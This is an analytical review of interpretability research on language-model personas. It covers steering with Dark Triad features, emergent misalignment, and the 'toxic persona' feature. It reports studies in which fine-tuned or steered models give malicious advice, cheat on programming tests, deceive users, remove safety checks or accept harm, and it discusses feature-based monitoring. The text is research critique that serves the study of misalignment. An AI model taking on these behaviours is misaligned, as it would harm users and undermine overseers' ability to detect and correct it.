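Even in people, broad traits predict single behaviours poorly, with correlations that rarely exceed 0.20. Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025), in *The Personality Illusion*, looked for similar links in 12 instruction-tuned models. Their tasks included a card game about risk, a test of social stereotypes, and moral dilemmas in which a user disagrees with the model's first answer. Only about 24% of the links between traits and tasks were statistically significant. Of those, 52% had the same direction as in people, close to the 50% expected by chance. The main exception was Qwen3-235B, for which 82% of the directions matched.

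Telling the models to be agreeable clearly raised their self-reported agreeableness, but had a weak and inconsistent effect on whether they gave in to the user.

Self-reports can even correlate negatively with behaviour. *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* (Jung, Lutz and colleagues, 2025) compared 17 models' scores on tests of sexism and racism with how they wrote reference letters for men and women and recommended neighbourhoods to Black and white users. Models that reported less prejudice tended to show more of it in these tasks.

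In *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026), Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues turned questionnaire statements into requests for advice. In one, a user has five minutes to book a cheap trip to Iceland but hasn't checked their savings or work schedule. All ten people surveyed preferred to wait, but Grok 4 recommended booking. All 25 models rated themselves below the midpoint for impulsiveness, yet when people disagreed about what to do, most models recommended the impulsive option more than half the time.

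That contrast is less striking than it seems, because the midpoint of a rating scale is not equivalent to half of a set of scenarios. Better evidence is that the models' self-ratings often failed to predict which models would give more impulsive advice.

### Can better tests solve the problem?

Some researchers argue that personality tests work for models, at least when adapted. Jung and colleagues cite a study by Serapio-García and colleagues that found a personality test reliable and valid for 8 of 18 models. That study simulated a sample of respondents by putting varied persona descriptions in the prompts, so it may mainly show that some models play characters consistently.

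*MindShift* (2025) concludes that the MMPI, a clinical personality inventory, is valid for language models. Prompts designed to raise or lower a scale moved the scores of large Qwen-2 and Llama-3 models in the intended direction in 95% to 100% of cases. But this result shows only that the answers follow the prompt. Han and colleagues found that answers can follow a prompt while behaviour hardly changes.

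*Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (Kocielnik, Han and colleagues, 2026) offers a stronger defence. It replaced broad traits with questions about a specific behaviour, such as whether the model intends to flip cards carefully in the card game. When the questions and the task were in the same conversation, the average correlation between answers and behaviour across three tasks was 0.40, similar to results for people. Under the same conditions, only 3 of 88 correlations between Big Five scores and behaviour were significant, fewer than the roughly four expected by chance.

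Much of this success disappeared when the questions and the task were in separate conversations. The correlation for giving in to a user's opinion fell from 0.47 to −0.07, probably because the model's answers had influenced its behaviour when both were in the same conversation. Only 2 of 11 models kept a clearly positive link overall. One was Llama-3.3-70B, the model that Berg and Lulla steered, but the result concerns specific intentions, not broad traits.

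Models' self-reports may fail to match their behaviour because the questions ask about human traits. Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, tested this explanation with 300 questions about habits such as needless refusals and unrequested disclaimers. The answers formed five reliable factors, but their average correlation with human ratings of the models' replies was only 0.09. The human ratings were not just noise, since they correlated at 0.51 with those of language-model judges. Verbosity had the highest correlation between self-report and human ratings, 0.40, but with only 25 models this could be chance.

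Contreras also found that models' self-reported responsiveness, roughly how well a model adapts to and engages with the user, correlated at 0.53 with language-model judges' ratings but only 0.18 with people's. This is a problem for studies that use such judges, because a steered model's self-report could agree with the judge's rating even if human readers notice little difference.

All these studies compare different models, or the same model under different prompts or settings, so they don't rule out a feature that changes both self-report and behaviour.

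### Steering with Dark Triad features

Berg and Lulla tested for such features in their May 2026 study. They steered Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct with the three features they had found by contrastive selection and, separately, with the three from their keyword search. For comparison, they also used a prompt describing a deeply Machiavellian person. They gave the model five tests:

- a questionnaire with 27 statements about Dark Triad traits
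- a questionnaire with 36 statements about empathy
- 12 described situations, written for the study, with ratings from 1 to 5 for how darkly the model would act
- 20 moral dilemmas in which causing harm brings either a small or a large benefit
- a sender-receiver game with six rounds, in which the model sees the payoffs of two options and recommends one to a trusting player

They ran each condition five times. The table shows the average results for three of the tests:

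| Condition | Dark Triad self-report (1–5) | Situations (1–5) | Harm accepted for small / large benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 2.56 | 1.38 | 20% / 20% |
| Contrast features, strength 0.2 | 2.72 | 1.60 | 18% / 40% |
| Contrast features, strength 0.4 | 3.31 | 2.15 | 48% / 50% |
| Contrast features, strength −0.4 | 2.51 | 1.33 | 40% / 36% |
| Keyword features, strength 0.4 | 2.96 | 1.33 | 46% / 56% |
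| Machiavellian prompt | 4.66 | 4.83 | 40% / 50% |

Berg and Lulla conclude that the contrast features change both self-report and behaviour, while the keyword features change only self-report. However, they measured behaviour by the model's ratings for the 12 situations, which are more specific than a statement like "I am manipulative" but are still the model's account of what it would do. In every test, they told the model in the system prompt that it was taking a personality questionnaire and should answer with a single digit.

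The empathy results have the same problem. At strength 0.4, the contrast features raised the callousness score from 1.77 to 3.73, while the score for understanding other people's emotions fell only from 3.92 to 3.50. Berg and Lulla compare this to people with Dark Triad traits, who often understand feelings they don't share. But both scores come from the steered model's questionnaire answers about itself. A test that required it to identify emotions would be better evidence that it still understands them.

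### How large is the effect?

For the 12 situations, Berg and Lulla report an effect size (Cohen's *d*) of 10.62, far above the 0.8 that usually counts as large. But the spread in this calculation is only the spread between five runs of one model on the same questions. The standard deviations were only 0.05 without steering and 0.09 with it:

d = (2.15 − 1.38) / √((0.05² + 0.09²)/2) ≈ 10.6

Sampling with less randomness would make the runs more alike and increase the effect size, *d*, even if the average answer stayed the same. The prompt's *d* is 106.89, mainly because its five runs were almost identical. The contrast features moved the average answer by 0.77 points, and the prompt moved it by 3.45.

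The spread across situations is a better guide than the spread across runs to whether the effect would extend to new situations. Ratings in four of the 12 situations rose by 2.0, 2.0, 1.6 and 1.4 points, which together make up 7.0 of the total rise of about 9.2 points. Two ratings did not change. If the other six rose equally, the standard deviation of the changes would be about 0.75, and uneven rises would make it larger. The effect size based on the spread across situations is therefore at most about 1, which is still considerable.

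General disruption probably doesn't explain all of the changes. Random answers would pull low ratings towards the midpoint of 3, but two rose from 2 to 4. Self-reported Machiavellianism also rose from 3.00 to 3.56, away from the midpoint.

### Do keyword features change only self-report?

The results on moral dilemmas contradict this claim. Both sets of features more than doubled the share of dilemmas in which the model accepted harm, and the keyword features had the larger effect when the benefit was large. If answers to dilemmas don't count as behaviour, ratings of described situations hardly do either.

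Steering with the contrast features in the opposite direction also raised the acceptance of harm, from 20% to 40% and 36%. Almost any disturbance may therefore change the answers to the dilemmas. Berg and Lulla didn't test random features, which would have shown whether this is the case.

The comparison also favours the contrast features. Berg and Lulla tried different numbers of features at different strengths, and chose three features at a strength of 0.4 because this worked well on the self-report and situation tests, which also supply the main results. The scores from this search closely match those of the contrast features, so the researchers evidently tuned the setting for the contrast features and reused it for the keyword features.

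Even if tested separately, three features per method would be too few for a reliable comparison of the methods. Berg and Lulla steered with each set of three together, so they compared only one combination per method. They ran each combination five times, which shows that the results are repeatable but not what effect other features from the same methods would have. A fairer test would use dozens of features from each method, plus random ones, and adjust each feature's strength so that all of them disturb the model equally.

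Berg and Lulla tested the contrast features one at a time. The ratings for the situations rose by 0.19 for manipulation, 0.34 for disregard for societal expectations and 0.32 for acting without consequences. These rises add up to 0.85, which is more than the combined rise of 0.77. This contradicts Berg and Lulla's statement that the combined rise is more than the sum, which would have suggested that the features reinforce each other.

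Two ratings do fit their interpretation, because they rose substantially only when all three features were active. However, three features also give a stronger total push than one. If a rating changes only once the push is strong enough, a single feature at a higher strength might have the same effect.

### Is deception separate from exploitation?

Berg and Lulla claim that exploitation and deception may depend on separate pathways in the model. The contrast features increased exploitation but had no effect on the sender-receiver game or the two situations about deception.

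The sender-receiver game probably can't test whether this model is willing to lie for gain, because the model seems to recommend option B whatever the payoffs are. It sent the same message when the researchers swapped the payoffs of the two options. Even the Machiavellian prompt, which pushed the self-report and situation scores close to their maximum, didn't change its answers.

The two deception situations are better evidence. In one, a colleague takes the blame for the model's mistake, and in the other, the model sells a car with a hidden defect. Both ratings were 1.00 with and without steering with the contrast features. They must have risen under the prompt, because an average of 4.83 over 12 situations means a total of 58 out of 60. The other ten situations could contribute at most 50, so these two must add up to at least 8 out of 10. The ratings can therefore change, but steering didn't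 change them.

Steering may have weakened the model's mild objections while its firm ones mostly held, whether or not they concerned deception. This would be a simpler explanation than separate pathways, and it fits the starting scores. The four ratings that rose most all started at 2.00. Since the overall average was 1.38, the other eight must have averaged about 1.07, so nearly all of them started at the minimum. The six of these that weren't about deception rose by only about 0.4 on average. The probabilities the model gave to the digits 1 to 5 would show whether steering had made it any less firm about deception.

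The categories are also debatable. Berg and Lulla count letting a useful misunderstanding continue as exploitation and claiming credit for a team's work as grandiosity, but most people would call both deceptive. The ratings for these two behaviours were among the four that rose most. In the moral dilemmas, steering made the model accept hiding a sexually transmitted disease from a partner, which most people would also call deceptive.

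Berg and Lulla suggest that safety training has made the model especially resistant to deception. Steering a version of the model without that training would help test this. A more realistic test of deception would have the model try to sell the defective car to a buyer who asks about its condition, and record whether the model mentions the fault.

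## Can one feature represent a whole character?

A character combines several traits. For example, a fictional pirate may be greedy, brave and superstitious, and readers who know him can guess how he would act in a new situation. A feature for a whole character should therefore change many kinds of behaviour at once, including some that share no vocabulary. The best-known candidate is a "toxic persona" feature in OpenAI's GPT-4o. Researchers found it while investigating why training a model to misbehave in one narrow area can make it misbehave in others.

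### Emergent misalignment

In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests answered with insecure code. The model then gave malicious answers to questions that had nothing to do with programming, an effect they called emergent misalignment. The effect largely disappeared when the training data presented the same code as material for a security course. The rate of misaligned answers depends heavily on the questions. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, cites 20% on eight selected questions and 6% on a set of 48.

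*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) reports the same effect after training on wrong advice in eight subjects, including health, law, car maintenance and maths. Correct advice did not cause it. When asked for quick ways to make money, a GPT-4o model trained on wrong advice about cars suggested a bank robbery and a Ponzi scheme. Reinforcement learning, in which a grader only scores the model's answers, had a similar effect on the reasoning model o3-mini. A score carries much less information than a written example, so the researchers suspect that training draws on something the model already represents.

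The OpenAI researchers think this feature represents a character. Their summary of the work, *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025), suggests asking "What sort of person would excel at the task we're training on". Someone who gives dangerous advice about brakes would probably give bad advice about money too. The model's training data describes many such people, and strengthening the model's representation of them would change its answers on every subject. Nadaf describes a rival account that needs no character, in which the directions that training adjusts for the narrow task also happen to affect unrelated behaviour.

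### The search for the feature

Wang and colleagues trained an SAE with 2.1 million features on the middle layer of GPT-4o's base model, with 64 features active per token. They then narrowed the features down in several steps:

1. They ran 44 prompts that tend to bring out misalignment through GPT-4o before and after fine-tuning, and averaged each feature's strength over the tokens.
2. They ranked the features by how much their strength rose, averaged over nine misaligned models, and kept the top 1,000.
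3. They steered the original GPT-4o with each of these at the same strength and kept the 40 that caused the most misalignment.
4. They adjusted the strength for each of the 40 so that at most 10% of answers were incoherent, and kept the ten strongest.

Each feature's number is its rank in the second step. Feature 10, the toxic persona, had the tenth-largest rise in activity but the largest steering effect. The other nine ranked between 31st and 573rd, so a shortlist of 30 would have missed all of them. Six of those nine relate to sarcasm, with labels such as "sarcastic advice" and "scathing review".

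Steering the original model toward feature 10 produced malicious answers, and steering misaligned models away from it made them behave better. OpenAI reports that steering away from the feature almost completely suppressed misalignment in models trained on insecure code but not in those trained on bad legal advice. Steered answers were sometimes incoherent or ended abruptly.

These pushes were large, with the third step adding a vector 0.4 times as long as a typical activation. If the 64 active features contributed equally and were perpendicular, each would contribute an eighth of the activation's length, or about a third of that push. Feature 10 may sometimes be much stronger than average, but the steering could easily have gone beyond its natural range. The negative steering also differs from ablating the feature.

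A different experiment gives better evidence that training would strengthen this feature. Wang and colleagues measured how well GPT-4o predicted the training answers while steering it with feature 10. Steering lowered the prediction loss on all the wrong-advice datasets and raised it on almost all the correct ones. Making the feature more active could therefore, alone, reduce the loss when training on wrong advice.

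### Detection and repair

The rise in feature 10's activity perfectly separated misaligned models from the others in the study. The researchers had shortlisted the feature because its activity rose in nine of those misaligned models, which makes the separation weaker evidence. A fairer test used mixtures of good and bad training data. The feature became clearly more active when 5% of the data was bad, while the misalignment score was still zero. Misalignment became visible at 25% bad data for health advice and 75% for code.

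The feature's activation also rose in a version of GPT-4o that the researchers had trained to cheat on programming tests. This model scored zero on the main misalignment test but was more likely than a control model to deceive users and remove safety checks in other tests. A monitor based on the feature would have given a useful warning.

A model misaligned by training on insecure code took little further training to repair. About 120 examples of secure code reduced its misalignment to 0.1%, which was a single ambiguous answer, and a similar amount of correct health advice reduced it to 0.5%. But the model retrained on health advice still wrote insecure code more often than the one retrained on secure code, and feature 10 did not return to its original level. Training on an unrelated subject seems to have suppressed the broad misbehaviour without fully undoing the original change.

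### The case for a character

Wang and colleagues give five pieces of evidence for the name "toxic persona":

- On web text, the feature is most active on quotes from morally questionable people.
- In chats, it is most active on offensive passages and on attempts to get around the model's safeguards.
- Among such attempts, it is most active on those that ask the model to play a character without scruples.
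- Steering with it makes the model answer like a comically evil character.
- The output words closest to its direction concern killing, attacks and executions.

One argument is that the feature represents a simulated character with consistent traits, rather than directly representing a single trait, because it so often appears together with distinct characters. Comparing three kinds of text could test this. A well-known villain politely ordering tea should activate a feature for his character. A calm memo approving a cruel plan should activate a feature for cruelty. An outraged complaint about late buses should activate only a feature for an aggressive tone.

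The published examples do not show which of these possibilities is correct. They include a wartime fighter pilot laughing about an attack on a crowd, a schemer in fan fiction who plans to force a boy into marriage, and a man who boasts about seducing women. These people have little in common except callousness, which is a trait. A feature for callous characters in general would be hard to distinguish from a feature for callousness.

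The evidence from attempts to bypass safeguards has a similar weakness. The feature's peak strength separated prompts that set up a character from ordinary prompts with an AUROC of 0.96, and from other attempts to bypass safeguards with an AUROC of 0.93. But a prompt counted as setting up a character only if the character was "transgressive" and described in detail, so the feature might be responding to the transgression. Detailed prompts also tend to be longer, which gives the feature more chances to reach a high peak. Testing prompts of equal length that set up harmless characters, such as a kindly librarian or a cheerful pirate, would show whether the feature responds to those characters too.

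The steering effects are somewhat better evidence. Steering with feature 10 made GPT-4o recommend more illegal acts and, in a separate test, made it more likely to remove safety checks. One would expect a character to affect both behaviours, even though they share little vocabulary, but a trait such as malice would also do so.

Feature 10 also does not account for everything the fine-tuned models do. When Wang and colleagues measured several kinds of misbehaviour separately, no fine-tuned model showed the same pattern as steering with any single feature. For example, many of the models gave wrong facts. Steering with a satire feature increased this behaviour, but steering with feature 10 did not. Training on obviously wrong advice activated features for satire and sarcasm in fiction, while training on subtly wrong advice activated one for understatement. If training creates a character, several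 features contribute to it, and the mixture depends on the training data.

### Could it be a trait or a tone?

A later OpenAI study makes tone a serious alternative. Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025), in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, compared good and bad answers from one model to the same prompts. They estimated how much each feature contributed to an answer with

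δ = −(g·d)·((a − ā)·d)

Here *a* is the activation, *ā* is the average activation over many prompts, *d* is the feature's direction, and *g* is the gradient of the model's prediction loss on the answer. The estimate is large when a feature is more active than usual and its activity makes the answer more likely. The researchers ranked features by their average δ for bad answers minus their average δ for good answers.

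Dupre la Tour and Mossing did this for two problems, emergent misalignment and a tendency to validate users' beliefs inappropriately. The same feature ranked first for both. Steering with it raised misalignment by 53% and undesirable validation by 40%, more than any other feature they tested. The web passages that activate it most are emotional political arguments, and the words it promotes include "outrage", "EVERYTHING" and "unacceptable". They call it the "provocative" feature.

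A villain and a flatterer are very different characters, so a feature that can produce both probably represents something they share, such as extreme and unqualified language. Feature 10 may still represent more than a tone, but a large effect on misalignment is not enough to show that a feature represents a character.

There is also evidence that a single trait can produce broad misalignment. Nadaf had Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct read identical answers after two system prompts, one describing the speaker as dangerously reckless and the other as cautious. The main differences between the activations gave a small group of directions. Adding these to the original model's activations raised the share of misaligned answers from 0% to as much as 45.4%, while at least 98% of answers remained coherent. A random vector of the same length had no such effect. The prompts contrasted recklessness with caution,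 so the method did not require a fuller character.

Su, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models*, use "character" in a similarly narrow sense, since each of their characters consists of one trait. They trained two models on answers that were evil, sycophantic or full of made-up facts. The evil answers caused much more misalignment than ordinary wrong advice did and barely changed the models' general knowledge. They conclude that training instils a character. However, it is unsurprising that openly evil answers teach a model to be evil more effectively than bad advice about cars does.

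A case from the Transformer Circuits Thread, where Anthropic publishes interpretability research, comes closer to a whole character. Claude Haiku normally answers a question about its age by stating that it is an AI. Steering with one feature from a preschooler persona, at three times its usual strength, changed the answer to "I'm 5 years old!" When the model plays the preschooler, this feature, related ones and a separate feature for difficulty also help produce the response that it doesn't know the answer to a hard problem. It still answers an easier question about the square root of 25. The preschooler role explains both the stated age and the lack of knowledge, which are quite different behaviours, but even this simple character involves several features.

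### Four open-weight models

In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) looked for similar features in four open-weight models. They fine-tuned each model on subtly harmful medical, legal or security answers and compared it with a copy trained on good answers from the same field, so that features for medicine or law would mostly cancel out. The models trained on harmful answers gave misaligned answers 17% to 35% of the time, compared with less than 0.5% for those trained on good answers.

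For each model and field, the researchers took the 200 features that were strengthened most and the 200 that were weakened most. Most of these features had no obvious connection to misalignment, so the researchers used the labels to choose about 30 per model for steering. They measured misalignment in 240 answers to eight questions, using the steering strength that worked best while leaving no more than 10% of answers incoherent.

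| Model | Strongest feature's label | Misaligned with steering | Highest rate after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | Harmful Jailbreak Persona | 62.1% | 35.0% |
| Gemma 2 9B | Prescriptive Gender Morality | 35.0% | 27.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Propagandistic Praise | 24.6% | 27.1% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Machiavellian Strategist | 16.3% | 26.7% |

Steering with a single feature beat fine-tuning only in the two Gemma models. The paper's summary also lists Llama, but it gives a fine-tuning rate of 22.9% and omits the higher rate for security. Three of the four effective Llama features and one Qwen feature had also appeared in an earlier replication that selected features differently, so the shortlists are not arbitrary.

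Vetter and colleagues also steered with 50 random features per model from the same strengthened groups, a control that many steering studies lack. In Gemma 2, Llama and Qwen, the best misalignment rate averaged 2.2% to 4.6% for the chosen features and at most 0.2% for the random ones. The labels therefore helped, although only 25 of the 126 chosen features caused coherent misalignment. These averages exclude Gemma 3, the model with the 62% result.

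Only the Gemma 3 feature closely resembles the toxic persona. It is active on requests for an "evil" or "uncensored" assistant, and steering with it makes the model describe itself as a harmful assistant. Steering with each of the three strongest Gemma 2 features produced a different answer to the same question: a megalomaniac's speech, a set of moral rules for men and women, and a call for mass mobilisation. Emergent misalignment evidently does not depend on one villainous character that all models share.

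### Bringing the assistant back

Fine-tuning also weakens features of the model's usual assistant character. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* (2025) examined the feature in GPT-4o whose activity fell most. It is most active on the marker that opens the assistant's turn, and also active on explanatory web text. Steering with this feature worked better than steering with any other, bringing misalignment below 1% in all the misaligned models with less than 1% of answers incoherent.

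Steering the original model away from assistant features had only limited success in making it misaligned. OpenAI therefore distinguishes features that drive misalignment, such as the toxic persona, from features that protect against it. A feature can also correct misalignment that it did not cause.

In Gemma 2, an open-weight model, strengthening a feature for polite expressions of uncertainty cut misalignment after medical training from 27.5% to 1.25%. Polite hedging is not a character, and its absence probably did not make the model malicious. The feature may work because a polite, tentative opening is hard to continue as a malicious character. Testing the feature with a fixed opening sentence would help settle this. Vetter and colleagues also found that the strongest features for causing misalignment in Gemma 2 and Qwen failed to suppress it across all three fields.

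### What text activates these features?

If the features existed before fine-tuning, they probably came from the original training text. The developers have not published that text, so Vetter and colleagues searched one million web documents from an open training corpus, spread evenly over 24 topics. For each of 23 features that caused misalignment, they ranked the documents by the feature's average strength.

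The top documents fell into a few recurring groups. Some described dark fictional characters, often on fan sites, and others concerned domination and abuse, including first-person accounts by victims. Features related to sarcasm were active on mocking or cynical writing about almost any topic. For some features, no topic supplied more than 10% of the top documents, which again suggests that the tone of a text can matter as much as the presence of a villain.

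This search shows what kind of text activates the features, but not which text created them. To get closer to a causal test, the researchers fine-tuned models on each feature's top 1,000 documents. Of the 23 features, 21 became more active. They then used documents for three of the features to test whether such text causes misalignment:

- **Human-written text:** A language model tidied the documents and added a matching user request to each. Training on these produced at most 4.6% misaligned answers, and 32% of that model's answers were incoherent.
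- **Newly written answers:** GPT-4o-mini used the documents as inspiration for new requests and answers. These produced up to 10.4% misaligned answers in Gemma 3, with less than 10% incoherent.
- **Random documents:** GPT-4o-mini did the same with random documents. At the same training settings, misalignment was 4.0% in Gemma 3 and 3.8% in Gemma 2, compared with 10.4% and 6.3% for the selected documents.

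Both the content and the form of the documents therefore matter. Vetter and colleagues suggest that the model already has the persona and that newly written answers link it to the assistant's role. A simpler explanation is that web text is so unlike a chat model's normal answers that training on it damages coherence first. Wang and colleagues had similar results with human-written answers and code, which did not activate feature 10 much. The ordinary GPT-4o showed misalignment only when it had also become incoherent. A version without safety training, which was slightly misaligned to begin with, showed misalignment even when it stayed mostly coherent.

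Whether the feature comes from the model being trained seems to matter less. After Gemma 2 trained on documents selected using Gemma 3's feature, 10.8% of its answers were misaligned, compared with 7.1% after it trained on documents selected using its own. A language model had also filtered the selected documents for misaligned content. Comparing these documents with villainous texts that a language model picked without using any features could show what the features contribute.

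### One feature or hundreds?

*Persona Subgraphs* (Murugan) gives a very different picture of how models represent characters. The study used SAE features and attribution graphs to examine eight personas in Gemma-2-2B. Each persona had 620 to 1,369 "signature" features that influenced its behaviour, mostly in layers 21–24 of 26. Pairs of personas shared an average of 21.3% of their features (range 15.9% to 27.1%).

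That overlap is larger than it sounds because it is the number of shared features divided by the number that at least one of the two personas uses. If each persona uses 1,000 features, an overlap of 21.3% means they share about 351, or 35% of each persona's features. Some of the shared features may relate more to playing any role than to a particular character.

The single-feature results and the count of hundreds of features are compatible because they measure different things. Wang and colleagues asked how far one feature in one layer can push the model's behaviour, while Murugan counted the features that help produce the behaviour across many layers. Pushing one feature in a middle layer can activate hundreds of later ones. Hundreds of features is also not an especially large number for a whole model. With 50 active features per token in each of 26 layers, a single token would have 1,300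 active features.

Many of the late features may only produce a persona's vocabulary. Arad and colleagues found that features in the last third of Gemma-2-2B's layers often promote particular words. A pirate persona would need features for ships, treasure and old-fashioned grammar, and a doctor persona would need different ones. Murugan reports that amplifying a persona's features reliably changes the model's output, but this does not show that all of them are needed, since a few could cause most of the effect.

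The two pictures conflict only if a single feature is supposed to contain everything the model needs to portray a character. Researchers could test this by steering with one middle-layer feature while holding the persona's later signature features at their normal values. If the character disappears, the single feature worked by activating the others, and if it remains, most of the signature features are unnecessary.

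Nadaf's removal experiments suggest that even a small group of directions does not account for all of a model's misalignment. Removing the group from a model that was already misaligned reduced misalignment by 36%, while removing random directions had almost no effect. Removing the group throughout fine-tuning cut misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, while removing random directions left them at 27.5%. But removing the group during fine-tuning also stopped the model from learning the narrow bad advice, so there was no bad behaviour to spread. The random directions also probably carried much less of the model's normal activity than the group did, which makes them a weak control.

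### Persona features in system cards

In 2025, Wang and colleagues proposed using SAE features as an early warning system during training. Their full method uses prompts already known to bring out the misbehaviour, both to rank the features and to test them by steering. Without such prompts, they tried only the ranking step, ordering all 2.1 million features by how much their activity changed on the fine-tuning data. The toxic persona feature came 58th, and the three main sarcasm features came 45th, 47th and 73rd. An auditor reading the labels of the top 100 would have found all four, but the researchers do not know how well anyone could test which features matter without knowing what misbehaviour to look for.

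Developers use SAE features to examine new models, but published evidence that they monitor persona features is lacking. In the February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6, a report on the model's abilities and safety, Anthropic says it experimented with SAE features and attribution graphs as practical tools in its alignment assessment. In April, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) introduced Claude Mythos Preview, then the company's most capable model. *White-Box Interpretability*, a third-party summary of how Anthropic inspected that model, lists features such as "strategic manipulation", "security bypass", "avoiding suspicion" and "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing", which describe actions and emotions rather than characters.

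Features for actions may be more practical for safety monitoring than features for characters. The toxic persona feature is active on villains in fiction, so a monitor using it could raise a false alarm when a novelist asks for a villain's dialogue. Comparing two versions of a model on the same prompts, as Wang and colleagues did, largely avoids this problem because any fictional villains in the prompts affect both versions.

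## What does an expertise feature respond to?

A feature labeled "expertise" could track the subject of a text, how much the user knows, the role the model is playing, or the model's ability to answer correctly. Researchers have found many features that track subjects, but very little evidence of one that tracks ability.

### SAEs trained on medical text

An SAE trained on general web text spreads its features across everything people write about, so few are left for any one field. O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby (2025), in *Resurrecting the Salmon*, trained SAEs for two Gemma 2 models on medical text alone, about 195,000 exam questions and answers. These SAEs explained about 15–20% more of the variance in the activations than Gemma Scope, Google DeepMind's public SAEs for the same models. A linear function could also predict more of Gemma Scope's reconstruction error than of the medical SAEs'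 error, which suggests that the general SAEs had missed directions an SAE could have represented.

The published example features from the medical SAEs and Gemma Scope differ clearly in subject. The medical examples include infectious mononucleosis, taste and fractures of the femur. Gemma Scope's examples, on the same kind of text, include the word "often", forms of "get", and the articles "a" and "an". The labels in both lists are about equally accurate, with an average F1 score (a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms) of 0.95.

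The comparison favours the medical SAEs because the researchers scored the labels on almost exactly the text used to train these SAEs. About 94% of the training examples come from a single collection of multiple-choice questions. Doctors' notes would be a fairer test. The paper also says that steering with the medical features gave more precise control, but it reports no results for this.

Even a medical feature with a high score may respond only to a word. The mononucleosis feature scored 1.00, but both published examples name the disease. They don't show whether the feature would also respond to a teenager's sore throat, swollen glands and weeks of tiredness, from which a doctor could recognise the disease. Another feature, which the paper calls the "Lapse Feature" and lists as clinically relevant, is active on a prolapsed heart valve and a prolapsed uterus. These conditions affect different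 organs, and the feature may just respond to the letters "lapse". Testing it on a sentence about a lapsed insurance policy would help show whether it does.

The language models were the same in both cases, and only the SAEs' training differed. The number of medical features therefore depends heavily on what the SAE was trained on, and is a poor measure of how much medicine the model knows.

### Public features labelled "expertise"

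Several features with "expertise" in their labels seem to track the word "expert". For example, one Neuronpedia feature in layer 30 of Llama-3.1-8B is labeled "terms related to expertise or specialists in various fields". It makes "ise", "ly", "witness" and "opinion" more likely, and "expert" itself less likely. We would expect this from a feature that is active on "expert" and helps predict what follows, as in "expertise" or "expert witness".

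Three labelling models gave three descriptions of a Gemma-2-2B feature on Neuronpedia, ranging from "keywords related to expertise or specialized skills" to "expert witnesses". The feature promotes "experts", "expertise" and the Spanish "expertos". A similar Neuronpedia feature in Gemma-2-9B promotes "experts" and "expertos", but not "expertise". The English and Spanish words are spelled almost the same, so promoting both doesn't show that the features represent a concept rather than a spelling. On Neuronpedia, a feature in the small model GPT-2 has one label about experts and another about the word fragment "pert".

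Features with the same label can also respond to different things. Two features in layer 11 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct are labelled "expert", but they have different second labels on Neuronpedia. One describes prompts that assign the model an expert role and contain the word "expert". The other describes words that highlight professional services, such as "professional" and "specialized". The first feature may respond to the role or just to the word "expert". Researchers could test this by checking whether it stays active on "You have practised cardiology for twenty years", which implies expertise without using the word.

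Other features are harder to interpret. On Neuronpedia, the feature labelled "expertise" is active on one token in 100,000, while one labelled "experience/expertise" is active more than a hundred times as often. Neither promotes words that have much to do with expertise. A count of the "expertise" features active while a model reasons could therefore include features that respond to word fragments, advertising or role instructions.

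### How much the user knows

The user-expertise direction in *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?* is a difference in means between expert and novice sentences, not an SAE feature. With *e* for this direction and *h* for the activation at a new text's last token, the expertise score is

E = h·e / ‖e‖

The researchers had GPT-5 write 100 questions for each of 20 common occupations, ranging from what an apprentice might ask to what a veteran might. They added a sentence such as "For reference, I am a developer" and measured the score in Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3-8B. In nearly every occupation, users with a relevant job scored higher than users from an unrelated field. This is good evidence that the direction represents more than a few phrases, because the sentences used to build it mention no occupation.

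Steering towards expertise also raised the reading level of the models' writing, and steering away from expertise lowered it. The researchers measured reading level by averaging two standard formulas, which use sentence length, syllables per word and the share of uncommon words.

An answer can have a higher reading level without being more technical. When a developer asked what to include in a first pull request (a proposed change to shared code), the Llama model steered towards expertise called the pull request "a significant milestone" that shows "dedication". The words are longer, but an expert would learn nothing from them. Steering away from expertise was more convincing, because the model began by explaining what a pull request is, as one would for a beginner.

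The researchers then asked the models whether to hire candidates for an IT job, using 111 CVs. Steering changed the share of candidates the models would hire:

| Model | Towards expertise | No steering | Away from expertise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 74.6% | 49.6% | 24.8% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 78.4% | 78.4% | 52.7% |
| Llama-3-8B | 98.9% | 95.3% | 41.2% |

The direction came from sentences in which users describe themselves, but here it affected judgements about somebody else. It may represent the competence of whoever the text describes, and may also partly represent a generally good impression. Steering Llama towards "collaboration" or "adaptability" raised the hiring rate to 100%, and the directions for most such qualities are similar. The study did not test random directions.

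The models also probably don't rely on this direction when nobody steers them. In Gemma-2-9B, accepted candidates had an average score of 67.46 and rejected candidates 67.09. In Llama, rejected candidates scored slightly higher (0.17 against 0.16), so the direction doesn't explain the decisions Llama makes without steering, although steering with it can change Llama's decisions.

### Bias in the expertise score

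The same study used the score to look for bias. It added statements such as "I'm a woman" or "I'm low income" to the questions, both with and without a stated occupation. Gemma-2-2B gave higher scores to White and Black users than to Hispanic and Asian users, while Gemma-2-9B gave high scores to low-income, Hispanic and Black users. Stating a relevant job usually narrowed the gaps in Gemma-2-2B and Llama, but often widened them in Gemma-2-9B. The gaps also varied by occupation, so an average over all 20 can hide a bias that affects only one, such as developers.

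The reading level of the answers hardly changed with race or gender, but in most occupations users who said they had a high income got more complex answers. The researchers conclude that tests of behaviour alone miss biases inside the model. That is plausible, but the score is taken at the full stop right after the added words, so it could also reflect the wording. A useful control would be to say the same thing about someone else, for example "my neighbour is low income".

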